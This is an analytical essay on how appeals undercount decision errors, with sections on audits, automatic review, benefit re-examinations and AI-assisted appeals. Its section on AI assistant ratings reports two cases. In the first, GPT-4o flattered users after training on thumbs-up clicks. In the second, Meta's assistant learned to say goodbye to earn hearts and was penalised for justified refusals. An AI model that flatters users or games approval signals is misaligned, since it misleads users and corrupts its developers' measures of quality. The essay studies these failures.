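Two recent papers develop this approach. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives bounds for comparisons between algorithms and human decisions. It obtains exact figures only if labels are missing at random among cases with the same recorded information, and every kind of case has a real chance of being checked. Appeals usually meet neither condition. *Hidden Tails* (2026) bounds the losses in the worst cases, then ranks further checks by how much uncertainty each would remove relative to its cost. An agency with money for only 50 checks could use that ranking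 to choose them.

With a random audit sample of the unappealed denials, the agency can replace the range with an estimate:

estimated errors = corrections + unappealed denials × share found wrong in the sample

In B, reviewers who checked 100 of the 964 unappealed denials would find about 19 wrong, for an estimate of 20 + 964 × 0.187, or 200 errors. In A, they would find about six, for an estimate of 100. With samples this small, the estimates could easily be off by 40 errors in A and 75 in B, but they would almost always show correctly which group had more errors. The agency could also use the audit to estimate e, then use e to weight the next year's corrections, as long as people's willingness to appeal stayed the same. As with the insurance audit, reviewers who read only the file would still miss errors that depend on a document missing from it.

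### Tests in simulated lending and in New York

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies a model that a lender keeps retraining on the people it accepts. It proves with a small example that this can end as far from the best model as possible, even if the population never changes. In the example, 90% of applicants are of one type and 10% are of another, and all of them would repay. The best version of the very simple model treats both types alike and accepts everyone. But if the first version slightly favors the smaller group, the lender accepts only that group and sees all of them repay. Retraining then increases the preference to its maximum. The lender never learns that the other 90% would have repaid, because it never lends to them.

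Their remedy is for the lender to estimate limits on how many rejected applicants would have repaid, then train the model on the worst case within those limits. The lender can estimate the limits from the applicants it accepted if people with similar credit scores have similar chances of repaying. For example, if 60% of people at one score repay and the chance changes by at most 15 percentage points for each step in the score, then between 45% and 75% of people one step lower would repay.

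They tested this in a simulation of lending to Black and white applicants, with 100,000 observations in each of 400 rounds. The bounds for rejected applicants narrowed to about 8 percentage points. The method came closer than any rival to a model with complete information. Adding data from earlier rounds without the bounds did almost no better than using accepted applicants alone.

The main test assumed that the lender knew how fast the chance of repaying changes with the score, which it couldn't learn from accepted applicants alone. In a further test, Valdrighi and colleagues estimated this rate from a small group of applicants accepted at random, so the remedy probably needs a little random checking too. The remedy also doesn't transfer directly to appeals, because people who appeal aren't typical of others with the same file. The lender in the tests accepts people by score alone, so the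 accepted applicants with a given score are typical of everyone with that score.

Data from a real city offer a closer parallel to appeals. *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) combines 9.6 million complaints from New York residents, about problems such as rats and damaged streets, with about a million government inspections from 2021 to 2023. It excludes inspections that complaints had probably triggered, so the rest work much like an audit sample.

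| Trained on | Correlation with later inspections | Correlation with later complaints |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complaints only | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| Complaints and inspections | 0.53 | 0.24 |

A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would be no match. The model trained on complaints was much better at predicting complaints but almost useless at predicting the conditions people complain about, so a city that tested it against future complaints would have chosen the wrong model.

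Under the same conditions, neighbourhoods with higher incomes, more graduates and more white residents complained more. Adding complaints still improved the predictions where inspections were scarce and complaints tracked real conditions, as they did for rats. Appeals could likewise improve predictions when combined with a small audit. The comparison isn't exact, because anyone can report a pothole, but usually only the person denied a benefit can appeal.

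### An overturned decision can teach the wrong lesson

Even a correct reversal can mislead a model if the record omits the reason for it. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) identifies three kinds of evidence that should lead an institution to reverse a decision: wrong data about the person, important evidence that the model didn't use, and conflicting predictions from other models that are just as well supported.

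The cause of an error matters for training as well as for challenging a decision. Suppose a reviewer restores a tenant's housing support because the software had matched her to a stranger's wages. If the agency changes the outcome to "entitled" but leaves the wages in her file, the next version learns that people with high wages qualify. The agency has to correct the wages before retraining, and repair the matching software. If the error arose because a medical letter wasn't among the model's inputs, retraining on the same inputs won't help. When equally good models disagree about a case, the original decision was partly arbitrary, and one reversal is weak evidence about which model to use.

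### Ratings of AI assistants

Companies that run AI assistants have a similarly incomplete record of mistakes. Users can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer, but most don't. Developers use the clicks to measure quality and as a reward in training, which makes highly rated kinds of answers more likely.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

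The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI gives no experiment that separates the causes. OpenAI says a small group of users tried the model before the release, and their ratings and usage looked good. Those tests couldn't be relied on to catch the problem, because they partly measured the same approval that the training had rewarded.

In a cleaner test at Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict which of the company's assistant's messages would receive a heart. Users gave one to about 0.1% of messages, and the researchers labelled every other message 0. This is the same choice as treating every unappealed denial as correct, except that here the lack of a reaction counts against the message. They then used the predictions as a reward in training the assistant and randomly assigned users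 to different versions of it.

| Weight on hearts in training | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so a message containing "bye" was twice as likely to get one. The assistant learned to say goodbye, sometimes repeatedly to users who hadn't finished. The reward also sometimes penalised justified refusals, which rarely get hearts. The 28% gain was small in absolute terms, from about 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to 128, with no information about what readers thought of the rest.

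### Can a company correct for who clicks?

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) treats ratings as missing not at random. The study used about 10,000 AI answers that GPT-4 had already scored, of which 62% counted as good. It simulated users who were up to ten times as likely to leave a rating when an answer was bad as when it was good. The raw ratings put the share of good answers at 26%. Weighting by the response rate for each topic raised this estimate only to 38%, because it ignores the difference in how often satisfied and dissatisfied people respond within a topic. Weighting by the ordinary appeal rate fails for the same reason.

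The paper's own method came much closer, with an estimate of 55% and a 95% range of 38–72%. It starts from assumptions about how often satisfied users click and how much more often dissatisfied users do. The range included the true value in all 50 repeats of the simulation.

The test favored the method by assuming that satisfied users click about 7% of the time, which is also the simulation's average. Morandi and Viswanathan say that an operator can read such figures off a dashboard, but a dashboard shows only how many answers get a thumbs-up. That number depends on both how many users are satisfied and how often those users click, and the method was meant to separate the two. When the simulated users had no bias towards rating bad answers, the method was off by 12.5 percentage points, while simple weighting was almost exact.

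Another approach is to ignore unclear reactions. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, retrained small language models every night on tasks that a separate program judged successful based on simulated users' reactions. In online shopping tasks, one version of the judge mistook polite remarks for approval when users had given up, and three of its five models collapsed after the first night's training. A later version ignored reactions without a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five models performed about as well as models trained on true outcomes, but their performance had declined by day 60, partly because clear verdicts were scarce.

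In a second set of tasks, the simulated customers couldn't see whether the assistant had done what they asked. The judge read their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the lessons it passed on came from failures for which the customer had thanked the assistant. Reading reactions more accurately can't fix that, because the customers didn't know the assistant had failed. The users were simulated and the groups of models were small, so the percentages may not carry over to real assistants, but the problem would still occur. Someone who asks an assistant about a drug interaction usually can't tell that a confident answer is wrong.

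### How far are ratings like appeals?

Ratings and appeals share a basic flaw when used as data, because whether a person responds depends on how good the answer or decision was. Silence is ambiguous in both cases. A system that learns from the responses can also improve its record without giving better answers or making better decisions. Meta's assistant did this by saying goodbye, and an insurer could do it by denying care to the patients least likely to appeal.

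The largest difference between appeals and user ratings is that somebody checks an appeal. A reviewer who overturns a denial has usually looked at the evidence, so the reversal is a fairly good sign of an error, whereas a thumbs-up is recorded without review. Appeals also come almost entirely from people who lost, while ratings include praise. A benefit agency doesn't usually count thanks from people it has overpaid as proof of accuracy, but training on thumbs-up clicks can reward an assistant for telling people what they want to hear.

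An appeal can also take weeks, which discourages many people with good cases but some with weak ones too. Clicking to rate an answer takes a second, so it discourages neither group, and a user may click because of the answer's tone without checking its content.

AI companies can also check a random sample more easily than a benefit agency can, because experts can review answers without tracing a claimant or requesting medical records. Some answers, though, are hard even for experts to judge. OpenAI had expert testers try its update before release. Some said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because users seemed to like it.

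## Which designs correct errors without waiting for an appeal?

An institution can look for its own mistakes instead of waiting for the people it wronged to report them. It can send cases to a second reviewer automatically, check decisions at random, apply the result of one person's successful appeal to everyone in the same position, or act on complaints that people file as a group.

### Automatic escalation

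In Medicare Advantage, the private plans for older Americans, an insurer that rejects a patient's appeal must send the case to an independent reviewer, even if the patient doesn't appeal again. If the reviewer sides with the patient, the insurer must authorise the care. Insurers in Medicaid managed care, which covers people with low incomes, and on the Affordable Care Act (ACA) marketplace don't have to send rejected appeals to a reviewer automatically.

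KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) compares the three markets, using figures the largest insurers published for 2025. Like the earlier counts, these figures don't show which denials were influenced by software.

| Market | Automatic outside review | Appealed denials overturned | Lowest insurer | Highest insurer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
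| Medicare Advantage | Yes | 67% | 40% (Kaiser Permanente) | Over 90% (Centene) |
| Medicaid managed care | No | 47% | 22% (CVS) | 81% (UnitedHealth) |
| ACA marketplace | No | 43% | 16% (Health Care Service Corporation) | 54% (Centene) |

The gap was even wider in 2019, when Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 82% of appealed denials at least in part and Medicaid insurers overturned 36%. HHS Office of Inspector General's *High Rates of Prior Authorization Denials by Some Plans* (2023) suggests automatic review is one reason. Insurers may check a denial more carefully on appeal if they know an outsider will see every denial they uphold.

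In 2019, outside reviewers appear to have changed few results. Of every 1,000 appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, insurers upheld about 180, and the independent reviewer overturned 9% of those, or 16. In the 14 states where Medicaid patients could request an outside medical review, only 5% of upheld denials got one, and reviewers overturned 46% of them. If insurers in those states upheld denials at the overall Medicaid rate, 1,000 appeals led to 640 upheld denials, 32 outside reviews and 15 further corrections. Automatically sending the other 608 denials to outside medical review would have produced about 55 more corrections at Medicare's 9% overturn rate, or 280 at Medicaid's 46%. If the patients who requested reviews had stronger cases than those who didn't, the true number is probably closer to 55.

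Evidence that automatic review changes insurers' behaviour is mixed. Centene overturned more than 90% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, which has automatic review, but no more than 54% in either of the other markets. However, UnitedHealth overturned 81% in Medicaid without automatic review. The markets also serve patients who need different care, and one may have more denials that can be reversed by supplying a missing document. KFF couldn't separate these explanations, because insurers don't have to report appeals by type of service or reason. Medicare Advantage plans also have a star rating to protect, so a programme that copied only the automatic review might see a smaller effect.

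KFF's averages are also rough because they weight insurers by membership rather than by number of appeals. Kaiser, whose members rarely appeal, therefore probably lowers the Medicare Advantage figure, which may partly explain why it is below the 80.7% in the federal data for 2024. The new figure also leaves out urgent requests and smaller insurers.

The patient or doctor still has to start the process, normally within 65 days of the denial, according to *Medicare Advantage appeals process explained*, a guide from ACAAI, an association of allergy doctors. KFF found that they appealed only 11.5% of denials in 2024, so automatic escalation couldn't help with the rest. If the independent reviewer also says no, the patient has to act again to get a hearing before a judge.

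Sending every denial to the independent reviewer would close the first gap, but the reviewer would have about 45 times as many cases, because insurers upheld only about 90,000 of 2024's 4.1 million denials on appeal. Many files would also lack the extra evidence that a doctor sends with an appeal.

Most of the states in the HHS inspector general's study offered no outside medical review in Medicaid. They usually said they lacked the resources or that the insurers' own appeals were adequate. The inspector general recommended in 2023 that the federal government require automatic review, but still listed the recommendation as unimplemented in early 2026.

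### Checking decisions at random

A random audit sample doesn't have to be very large. If p is the expected error rate and d is the margin of error the agency will accept, the number of cases it needs for 95% confidence is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

To estimate an error rate of about 10% to within 2 percentage points, the agency needs a sample of about 865 cases (3.84 × 0.09 ÷ 0.0004). If it drew many samples of that size, about 95% of them would give an estimate between 8% and 12%. It needs roughly the same number whether it made 50,000 decisions or 5 million. Halving the margin to 1 point takes four times as many cases, about 3,460.

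A sample large enough for the whole agency can still be too small for a group within it. If a tenth of the decisions concern people who speak little English, a sample of 865 will include about 87 of those decisions. The margin of error for that group is about 6 points, so a true error rate of 10% could easily appear as 4% or 16%. To get within 2 points, the agency needs about 865 cases from that group, and ten groups would need 8,650 in total. Even with 865 cases from each of two groups, the margin on the difference between their error rates is about 2.8 points, because both estimates are uncertain.

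Large-scale sampling is already routine for some decisions. In the UK, the DWP samples payments for errors in benefits that account for 91% of benefit spending in 2025–26, according to the National Audit Office. The US government checks a sample of Medicare Advantage denials every year. But of the 37 states the inspector general surveyed, only 13 regularly did the same for Medicaid. Several of those 13 found wrong denials, including refusals of drug treatment, hospital care and health screening for children. Another nine states checked denials only in response to events such as complaints or disputes, so their checks had the same selection problem as appeals.

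An audit measures errors much better than it corrects them. If 10% of 50,000 denials are wrong, auditing a sample of 865 will lead to about 87 corrections and leave more than 4,900 errors uncorrected, unless the agency uses what it learns to find the others.

The auditors may also repeat the original mistake. If they miss half the errors, a true error rate of 10% will look like 5%, and a larger sample will only make the agency more certain of the wrong figure. Hiding the first decision from the auditors reduces the temptation to agree with it, but doesn't help if everyone is following the same wrong rule. For several years, the DWP's guidance on PIP misstated the law on help with meeting people. Auditors who followed that guidance would have marked the resulting refusals as correct.

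### Extending one person's win to everyone affected

A single claimant's case, known as MM, exposed the misreading. PIP assessors award points for difficulty with everyday activities, including meeting people face to face. Needing "prompting" scores two points fewer than needing "social support". In July 2019, the UK Supreme Court ruled that prompting counts as social support if it comes from someone with training or experience in helping people in social situations. It also ruled that help before or after a meeting can count.

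The DWP changed its guidance in September 2020. A year later, it began to re-examine decisions that officials had made under the old guidance since April 2016, when a lower court had ruled in the case. The minister, Timms (2026), told Parliament that the department had reviewed 350,000 cases and made 48,000 back payments, worth £270 million. That is about one payment for every seven cases, averaging £5,600.

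The exercise took more than four years and ended in November 2025, more than six years after the Supreme Court's ruling. The DWP gave priority to people who were terminally ill or had recently died, but its *PIP administrative exercise for MM* (2026) reports that in fewer than 100 cases the department owed money and could not find anyone to pay.

Not everyone got an automatic review. The DWP's records listed about 326,000 people who had scored points for prompting and might gain from the ruling, so officials reopened their cases. The records didn't show who had scored nothing because their help came before a meeting. The department therefore wrote to about 275,000 people who might be in that position and invited them to get in touch, which the government called "a more proportionate approach" in UK Parliament's *Personal Independence Payment (PIP) Update* (2023). Only about 4,800 of them,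 or fewer than 2%, asked for a review. (The first version of the DWP's report listed these figures under the wrong group, and the DWP revised that part six days later.)

Few people replied to the letter, but most of those who didn't had probably lost nothing. The DWP also checked, without being asked, about 31,000 people in the same group who had died or were terminally ill. Those checks and the 4,800 requests led to about 220 payments. If the people who didn't reply were owed money at the same rate, about 1,700 of the 270,000 missed out. This is a rough guess, because people near the end of their lives may not be typical of the group.

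An exercise like this depends on finding the people affected. After another PIP ruling, on help with managing treatment, the DWP had no direct record of who they were. It looked at people with diabetes and a second condition, such as a learning disability or severe sight loss, reviewing 44,000 cases and making fewer than 100 payments, worth £188,000 in total. It paid an average of about £4 per case reviewed, compared with about £770 in the MM exercise.

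Reviews on this scale also take staff away from other claimants. The government said in Hansard (2018) that it had recruited more than 250 extra staff for an earlier PIP review and would delay some reassessments of people moving to PIP from an older benefit.

Some of the new reviews were also wrong. The DWP changed about 390 of its MM review decisions after claimants asked for a mandatory reconsideration, and paid them a total of £2.8 million, or about £7,200 each. It hasn't published how many people asked, so the success rate is unknown.

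People may not want an agency to reopen a decision that is partly in their favour. Timms said that these exercises, unlike an ordinary mandatory reconsideration, should not have reduced anyone's PIP. That promise leaves some overpayments in place, which seems a fair trade-off when the department made the mistake and the claimant didn't ask for the review.

Privacy is harder to protect. To find people, the DWP had to search its records for psychiatric conditions, diabetes and terminal illness. It already held that information, but an agency that had to get it from hospitals would spread sensitive data about people who never asked for help. Even a letter can reveal a diagnosis to whoever opens it, so it should name the benefit and leave out the condition.

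Refunds are much simpler when records show both the mistake and how much each person paid because of it. When Australia's government agreed to refund Robodebt payments without applications, officials could identify the debts that relied on averaged incomes and see what each person had paid, so they didn't need to reassess anyone's circumstances. The government had collected an average of nearly A$2,000 from each person who paid.

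The DWP has also corrected State Pensions from its own records. Between January 2021 and March 2025, it found 130,948 underpayments and repaid £804.7 million, according to ClearScore's *State Pension underpayments* (2026). Most of those affected were women whose pensions should have risen because of their husbands' contributions.

Few of the people affected by a mistake are likely to be fighting it when a court rules. The Ministry of Social Development's *The High Court ruling about ACC LOPE payments* (2026) estimates that a ruling on New Zealand's welfare payments affected about 37,500 people, going back to 1998. Only 39 had a case pending at the time. Some errors are too small for anyone to fight. The UK government has to repay £19 million to about 3.2 million people, or about £6 each, after taxing pensions incorrectly, according to Law360's *Gov't Forced To Hand Back £19M After Pension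 Tax Errors*.

### Complaints by groups

People with small losses can sometimes challenge a decision together. If a software fault costs 500 people $300 each and proving the fault costs $5,000, none of them has a financial reason to do it alone, but together they have $150,000 at stake. They can also compare their cases and notice a pattern that no single member could see.

In several of the 43 AI disputes that Pi and colleagues studied, a group won a change for everyone affected. In 2020, after students protested against an algorithm that had set their A-level grades, the UK government withdrew it and corrected the grades within the year. Pi and colleagues found that disputes ended quickly when the harm was obvious, one institution was clearly responsible, and that institution had a cheap alternative.

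Other groups won much less or waited much longer. Arkansas used an algorithm that cut home-care hours for nearly half of the people it assessed. Officials gave individual plaintiffs exceptions and back pay but resisted an audit of the system. The state abandoned the algorithm only after lawsuits and a public outcry. In Idaho, people who challenged a formula for disability care budgets won a promise in 2017 to replace it, but the state still hadn't fully done so by 2026.

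These cases can't show how often group complaints succeed, because Pi and colleagues chose disputes that had left a public record and stopped adding cases when new ones showed no new kinds of behaviour. A group that complained quietly and failed would probably not be included.

The Arkansas case also shows why a group's successful lawsuit may not help people outside the group. Paying the people who sued costs an agency less than changing its software. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that an impartial second look should come with remedies that "fix both outcomes and rules".

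### A duty to investigate reversals

A regulator could require an institution to look for the cause when its reviewers keep overturning the same kind of decision. In June 2026, the HHS Office of Inspector General treated the 95% overturn rate for nursing-facility denials as a reason to question insurers' first decisions. A companion report calls for action on differences in denial and overturn rates between insurers and their contractors, according to ADvancing States' *Office of Evaluation and Inspections Data Briefs*.

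Of the 37 states in the inspector general's 2023 report on Medicaid, 22 used data on denials to oversee insurers, and some of them tracked how often insurers' denials were overturned. One state used the results of outside medical reviews to deal with clinical criteria that kept leading to reversals. The other 15 states reported no such monitoring, and seven of those had at least one insurer that denied more than a quarter of requests.

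The rule for starting an investigation affects which errors get fixed. Suppose an agency investigates whenever ten reversals have the same cause. One software fault leads to 40 wrong refusals in group A, and a separate fault leads to 40 in group B. If half of the people wrongly refused in A appeal, a tenth of those in B appeal, and all of them win, the agency gets 20 reversals from A and four from B. It repairs the fault in A but doesn't investigate the one in B.

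A better rule would make the agency's response depend on why a decision was reversed. If a reviewer finds that software matched a tenant to a stranger's wages, the agency should check every other match the software made in the same way, even if nobody else has complained. A reversal based on what one claimant said at a hearing gives the agency much less reason to check other cases. When Australian officials accepted tribunal defeats over Robodebt in 2017, this rule would have required them to examine every other debt calculated from averaged income.

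## Does help with appealing, including help from AI, narrow the gap?

A charity can help people appeal an agency's decisions even if it can't make the agency check them. This help can raise the number of appeals without narrowing the gap between the people who appeal most and those who appeal least. Suppose a leaflet raises the share of wronged people who appeal from 40% to 50% in one group and from 5% to 8% in another. The gap grows from 35 percentage points to 42, and the first group gains more corrections. But wronged people in the first group are now about six times as likely to appeal as those in the second, down from eight times, so comparing the two groups' corrections is slightly less misleading.

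### Letters to Texas homeowners

In Dallas County, Texas, homeowners can appeal the appraisal district's valuation of their home for free, online or by post. In 2020, 8.4% of homeowners appealed on their own and another 8.4% through a paid agent. Owners of homes worth over $500,000 appealed 42% of the time, compared with 9% for homes worth less than $100,000. Hispanic households were 3.6 percentage points less likely to file their own appeal than white households that owed the same tax.

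Nathan, Perez-Truglia and Zentner (2025), in *My Taxes Are Too Darn High*, tested whether letters would help by mailing them to 50,394 households, chosen at random from 78,462 that hadn't yet appealed in 2020. A basic letter directed people to a step-by-step guide on a website. A longer version added a ready-made argument, based on a similar home nearby that had sold for 5–20% less than the district's valuation.

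Without a letter, 8.7% of households filed their own appeal. The basic letter raised that share by 1.8 percentage points and the longer one by 3.5. Nathan and colleagues estimate that only about 70% of households read their letter, so the longer letter would have raised the share by about 5 points among those who read it.

The letters seem to have done more than remind people of the deadline. The basic letter had a similar effect whether or not the household had just received an official notice of its valuation, and many people copied the suggested value into the form.

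About 75% of the extra appeals prompted by the longer letter succeeded, compared with 78% of appeals by households that got no letter. The effort of filing had therefore been holding back people whose chances were about as good as those of the people who filed anyway. This is evidence against the idea that a little inconvenience removes weak cases.

But the success rate doesn't show that three-quarters of those valuations were wrong. Officials at several Texas appraisal districts told the researchers that owners mostly use appeals to complain about high taxes. Some owners appealed even though an independent estimate put their home's value above the district's. An owner with a correct valuation could also win by pointing to one cheap sale nearby, which the longer letter supplied.

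### The price of filing friction

Nathan and colleagues estimated the dollar value of filing friction using a rule that limits how fast the taxed value of a main home can rise. An owner whose home had a taxed value of $200,000 last year can be taxed on at most $220,000 this year. If the district now values the home at $230,000, the first $10,000 of any reduction saves the owner nothing this year.

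Just above the limit, each additional $10,000 of valuation reduced the potential saving by about $209 and the appeal rate by 4.5 percentage points. Each extra $100 of potential saving therefore raises the appeal rate by about 2.1 points. The longer letter raised the rate by 5 points among people who read it, as much as an extra saving of about $232 would have.

That figure is a minimum, because people who got the letter still had to file the form and perhaps argue their case. It is also rough, since it assumes that owners think only about this year's tax and that people prompted to appeal by a letter are like those prompted by potential savings. Still, it helps explain why so few people use a free procedure. People who appealed in 2020 saved only $338 on average, including those whose appeals failed.

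### Who should get the letter?

The longer letter raised appeals among Hispanic households by 2.55 points. Nathan and colleagues compare this with the 3.6-point gap and conclude that letters aimed at poorer or Hispanic households could do much to equalize access.

Which households the mailing targets matters a great deal, because the effect on Hispanic households was 2.55 points, less than the average of 3.5. Hispanic households made up about a fifth of the sample, so the effect on everyone else must have been nearly 3.8 points. The rough calculation below estimates what different mailings would do, assuming the same 3.6-point gap separated Hispanic households from all others in the experiment.

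| Who gets the longer letter | Hispanic households that appeal | Other households that appeal | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 5.8% | 9.4% | 1.6 |
| Hispanic households only | 8.3% | 9.4% | 1.1 |
| Everyone | 8.3% | 13.2% | 1.6 |

Sending the letter to everyone would widen the gap to nearly 5 points and leave the ratio about the same. The difference between 2.55 and 3.8 could be partly due to chance, but these results give no evidence that a general mailing would narrow the gap. The result was similar in the Indianapolis trial, where a guide helped both groups and only a guaranteed payout favoured minority owners.

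The whole mailing cost less than 25 cents per household, and a county or charity could target letters by home value or by whether a household had ever appealed.

### Telling people what they could save

Simpler help might work if people don't appeal because they don't know that appeals can save money or that their neighbours file them. *Does Tax Avoidance Trickle Down?* (Holz, Perez-Truglia and Zentner, 2025) tested this in Dallas County in 2022 with 3,681 homeowners who answered an online survey. The survey showed each person a random selection from three facts about the previous year: the average saving from an appeal among similar homes, the share of owners of similar homes who had appealed, and the share of the richest 1% who had appealed. Everyone received filing instructions at the end.

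Each extra $100 that people expected to save raised their chance of appealing by 1.3 percentage points. Their beliefs about other people's appeals made no detectable difference. Learning that the richest 1% appeal more often made people feel the system was less fair, but it didn't make them more likely to appeal. Of the 84 experts the researchers had asked for forecasts, 70% predicted that telling people how often the richest owners appeal would raise appeals, and 76% predicted that telling them how often owners of similar homes appeal would.

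Accurate information about savings could even reduce appeals, because it gives many people less reason to file. Before the survey gave them any facts, participants overestimated the typical saving by an average of $591, putting it at about twice the actual amount.

These homeowners were unusually keen to appeal. About 45% of those who received none of the three facts did so, and people who expect a large saving are probably more likely to answer a survey about appeals. Someone who has never heard of appeals might react more strongly to learning that their neighbours file them.

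Participants did support targeted help. When the researchers offered to help another household appeal, 85% of participants were willing to give up $30 for that help to go to a household in the poorest 1%, but only 32% were willing to do so for one in the richest 1%. The researchers carried out a choice for only one in every hundred participants, so those who agreed had a real but small chance of giving up the money.

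### A website with a chatbot

A chatbot can answer questions that a letter doesn't cover. In May 2026, Holz and colleagues tested one with 645 households in Dallas County. Every household got a website with details of its property, filing instructions and evidence for an appeal. For a randomly chosen half, the site also had an AI chatbot that could discuss their case.

| | Website only | Website and chatbot |
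| --- | --- | --- |
| Filed without an agent | 41.4% | 50.5% |
| Average time on the site | 12.1 minutes | 17.3 minutes |

Of the households with the chatbot, 78% started a conversation. If the chatbot had no effect, a difference at least as large as the 9.1-point rise in filing would arise by chance about 2% of the time (p = 0.021). AI's effect on filing may be larger than 9.1 points, because some people in the website-only group may have used a general tool such as ChatGPT. In a companion survey, 40% of Texas homeowners who had appealed without help had used one.

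The website already explained how to file. According to Holz and colleagues, the chatbot mainly helped people make judgements, such as which nearby homes best supported their case. People with the chatbot were also more likely to upload their own evidence instead of relying only on the site's prepared reports.

The chatbot's 9.1-point effect isn't directly comparable to the longer letter's, though it is nearly twice as large. The letter reached people who mostly had no plans to appeal, whereas the chatbot's users had already responded to a postcard and opened a website. The trial's registration, Holz (2026), *Artificial Intelligence and Tax Behavior*, describes a plan to send 45,200 postcards and exclude households that had already appealed or hired an agent. The 645 participants were about 1.4% of the households invited. If all of them had received the chatbot, they would have filed about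 59 more appeals than with the website alone, or roughly one more for every 770 postcards.

### Did the chatbot widen the gap?

The chatbot increased filing less among owners with less education, owners of cheaper homes and minority owners. Holz and colleagues read this as suggestive evidence that the chatbot widened existing gaps, but they describe the differences as imprecisely estimated, and not all were statistically significant.

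The trial was too small to measure this difference precisely. Splitting 645 households by both home value and website version leaves about 160 in each of four groups. The margin of error on the difference between the chatbot's gains in the two home-value groups is therefore about 15 points, larger than the chatbot's whole effect. The researchers give some weight to finding the same pattern for education, home value and race, but those characteristics overlap, so one group of owners who got little from the chatbot could produce all three results.

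The pattern is still plausible, because people have to know what to ask a chatbot and how to recognise a useful answer. It also fits the letters' smaller effect on Hispanic households. A larger trial could test this explanation by having the chatbot ask the questions and draft the appeal for a random half of its users.

The published results cover only filing, so it isn't yet known whether the extra appeals succeeded. The registration lists success as an outcome the team could study from county records. Success rates matter because the team expected the chatbot to help people work out whether an appeal was worth filing. If it did, it should have discouraged some hopeless appeals as well as encouraged good ones.

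The registration also includes 16,274 households that were to receive no postcard. Comparing them with the households that got one would show whether the invitation and website together changed the gap across the county, counting people who threw the postcard away.

### AI-written claims and complaints

Evidence from courts and tribunals, where people make the decisions, is much weaker than evidence from a randomised trial. Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims* reports that the UK backlog of individual claims also grew by 55% in a year, to 64,000, and that judges believe AI is increasing the number and complexity of submissions. EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026) puts the backlog at about 70,000 by the end of June 2026 and adds that the judges called their evidence on complexity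 anecdotal.

These are new claims against employers, not appeals, and they can rise for other reasons, such as a shortage of jobs. Guy and Tomlinson (2026), in *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review*, ask whether AI also helps explain growing caseloads at the tribunals and ombudsmen that handle complaints against government. They point out that a rise can be a good sign if it means more people have access to justice.

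The claim that AI-assisted messages create extra work for staff is more believable than any particular estimate of how much. Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, quotes a senior caseworker for a British MP who thinks half of the emails her office receives involve AI. People can write these messages in minutes, but staff take far longer to read and answer them. She can't know for certain which emails a chatbot wrote, but she has done the job for ten years and finds it more exhausting now.

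Some of the extra reading is wasted because chatbots invent legal authorities. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) describes how the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases that year with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems, including fictitious rulings and laws. Lawyers made such mistakes too, including a barrister who relied on an AI-invented ruling in a $21 million dispute between two oil companies.

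The count of 25 cases is a minimum, because it includes only problems that somebody noticed and a judge mentioned in a published decision. It also doesn't measure how often AI helped someone make a good argument, which a judge has no reason to mention.

Free AI translation could help many people without a lawyer who now miss deadlines or leave out evidence, but only if reviewers can trust it. In *AA v SOSHD*, Lee (2026) discusses a UK immigration appeal in which the tribunal had to consider how much weight to give a witness letter that ChatGPT had translated.

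Courts may respond by limiting what they read. In October 2026, Justice Susan Griffin of British Columbia's Court of Appeal warned that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to AI filings (Mach, 2026, *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*). A page limit would affect everyone roughly equally, but a new fee would bring back the kind of barrier that kept poorer people from appealing before AI made the writing easy.

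### More errors found, or more weak cases?

Making appeals easier can do both at once. In the first example, groups A and B each had 1,000 denials, of which 100 were wrong in A and 200 in B. Suppose AI makes filing so easy that, among the people who use it, 80% of the wrongly denied and 60% of the rightly denied appeal. Reviewers still get every case right.

| | Appeals in A | Corrections in A | Appeals in B | Corrections in B | Overturn rate |
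| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 140 | 50 | 36 | 20 | 40% |
| Only A uses AI | 620 | 80 | 36 | 20 | 15% |
| Both groups use AI | 620 | 80 | 640 | 160 | 19% |
| No AI, but advisers help B | 140 | 50 | 180 | 100 | 47% |

If only A uses AI, the agency receives nearly four times as many appeals, and its picture of where errors occur becomes even more distorted, with four times as many corrections in A as in B. If both groups use it, corrections more than triple, and for the first time B has twice as many as A, which matches the true ratio of errors. But the overturn rate falls from 40% to 19%. An agency that tracked only that rate would conclude that AI had added many weak appeals and miss that it had also added 170 good ones.

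In the last row, advisers raise B's appeal rates to match A's, so 50% of the wrongly denied and 10% of the rightly denied appeal. The corrections again have the right proportions, and reviewers read a quarter as many appeals as when both groups use AI.

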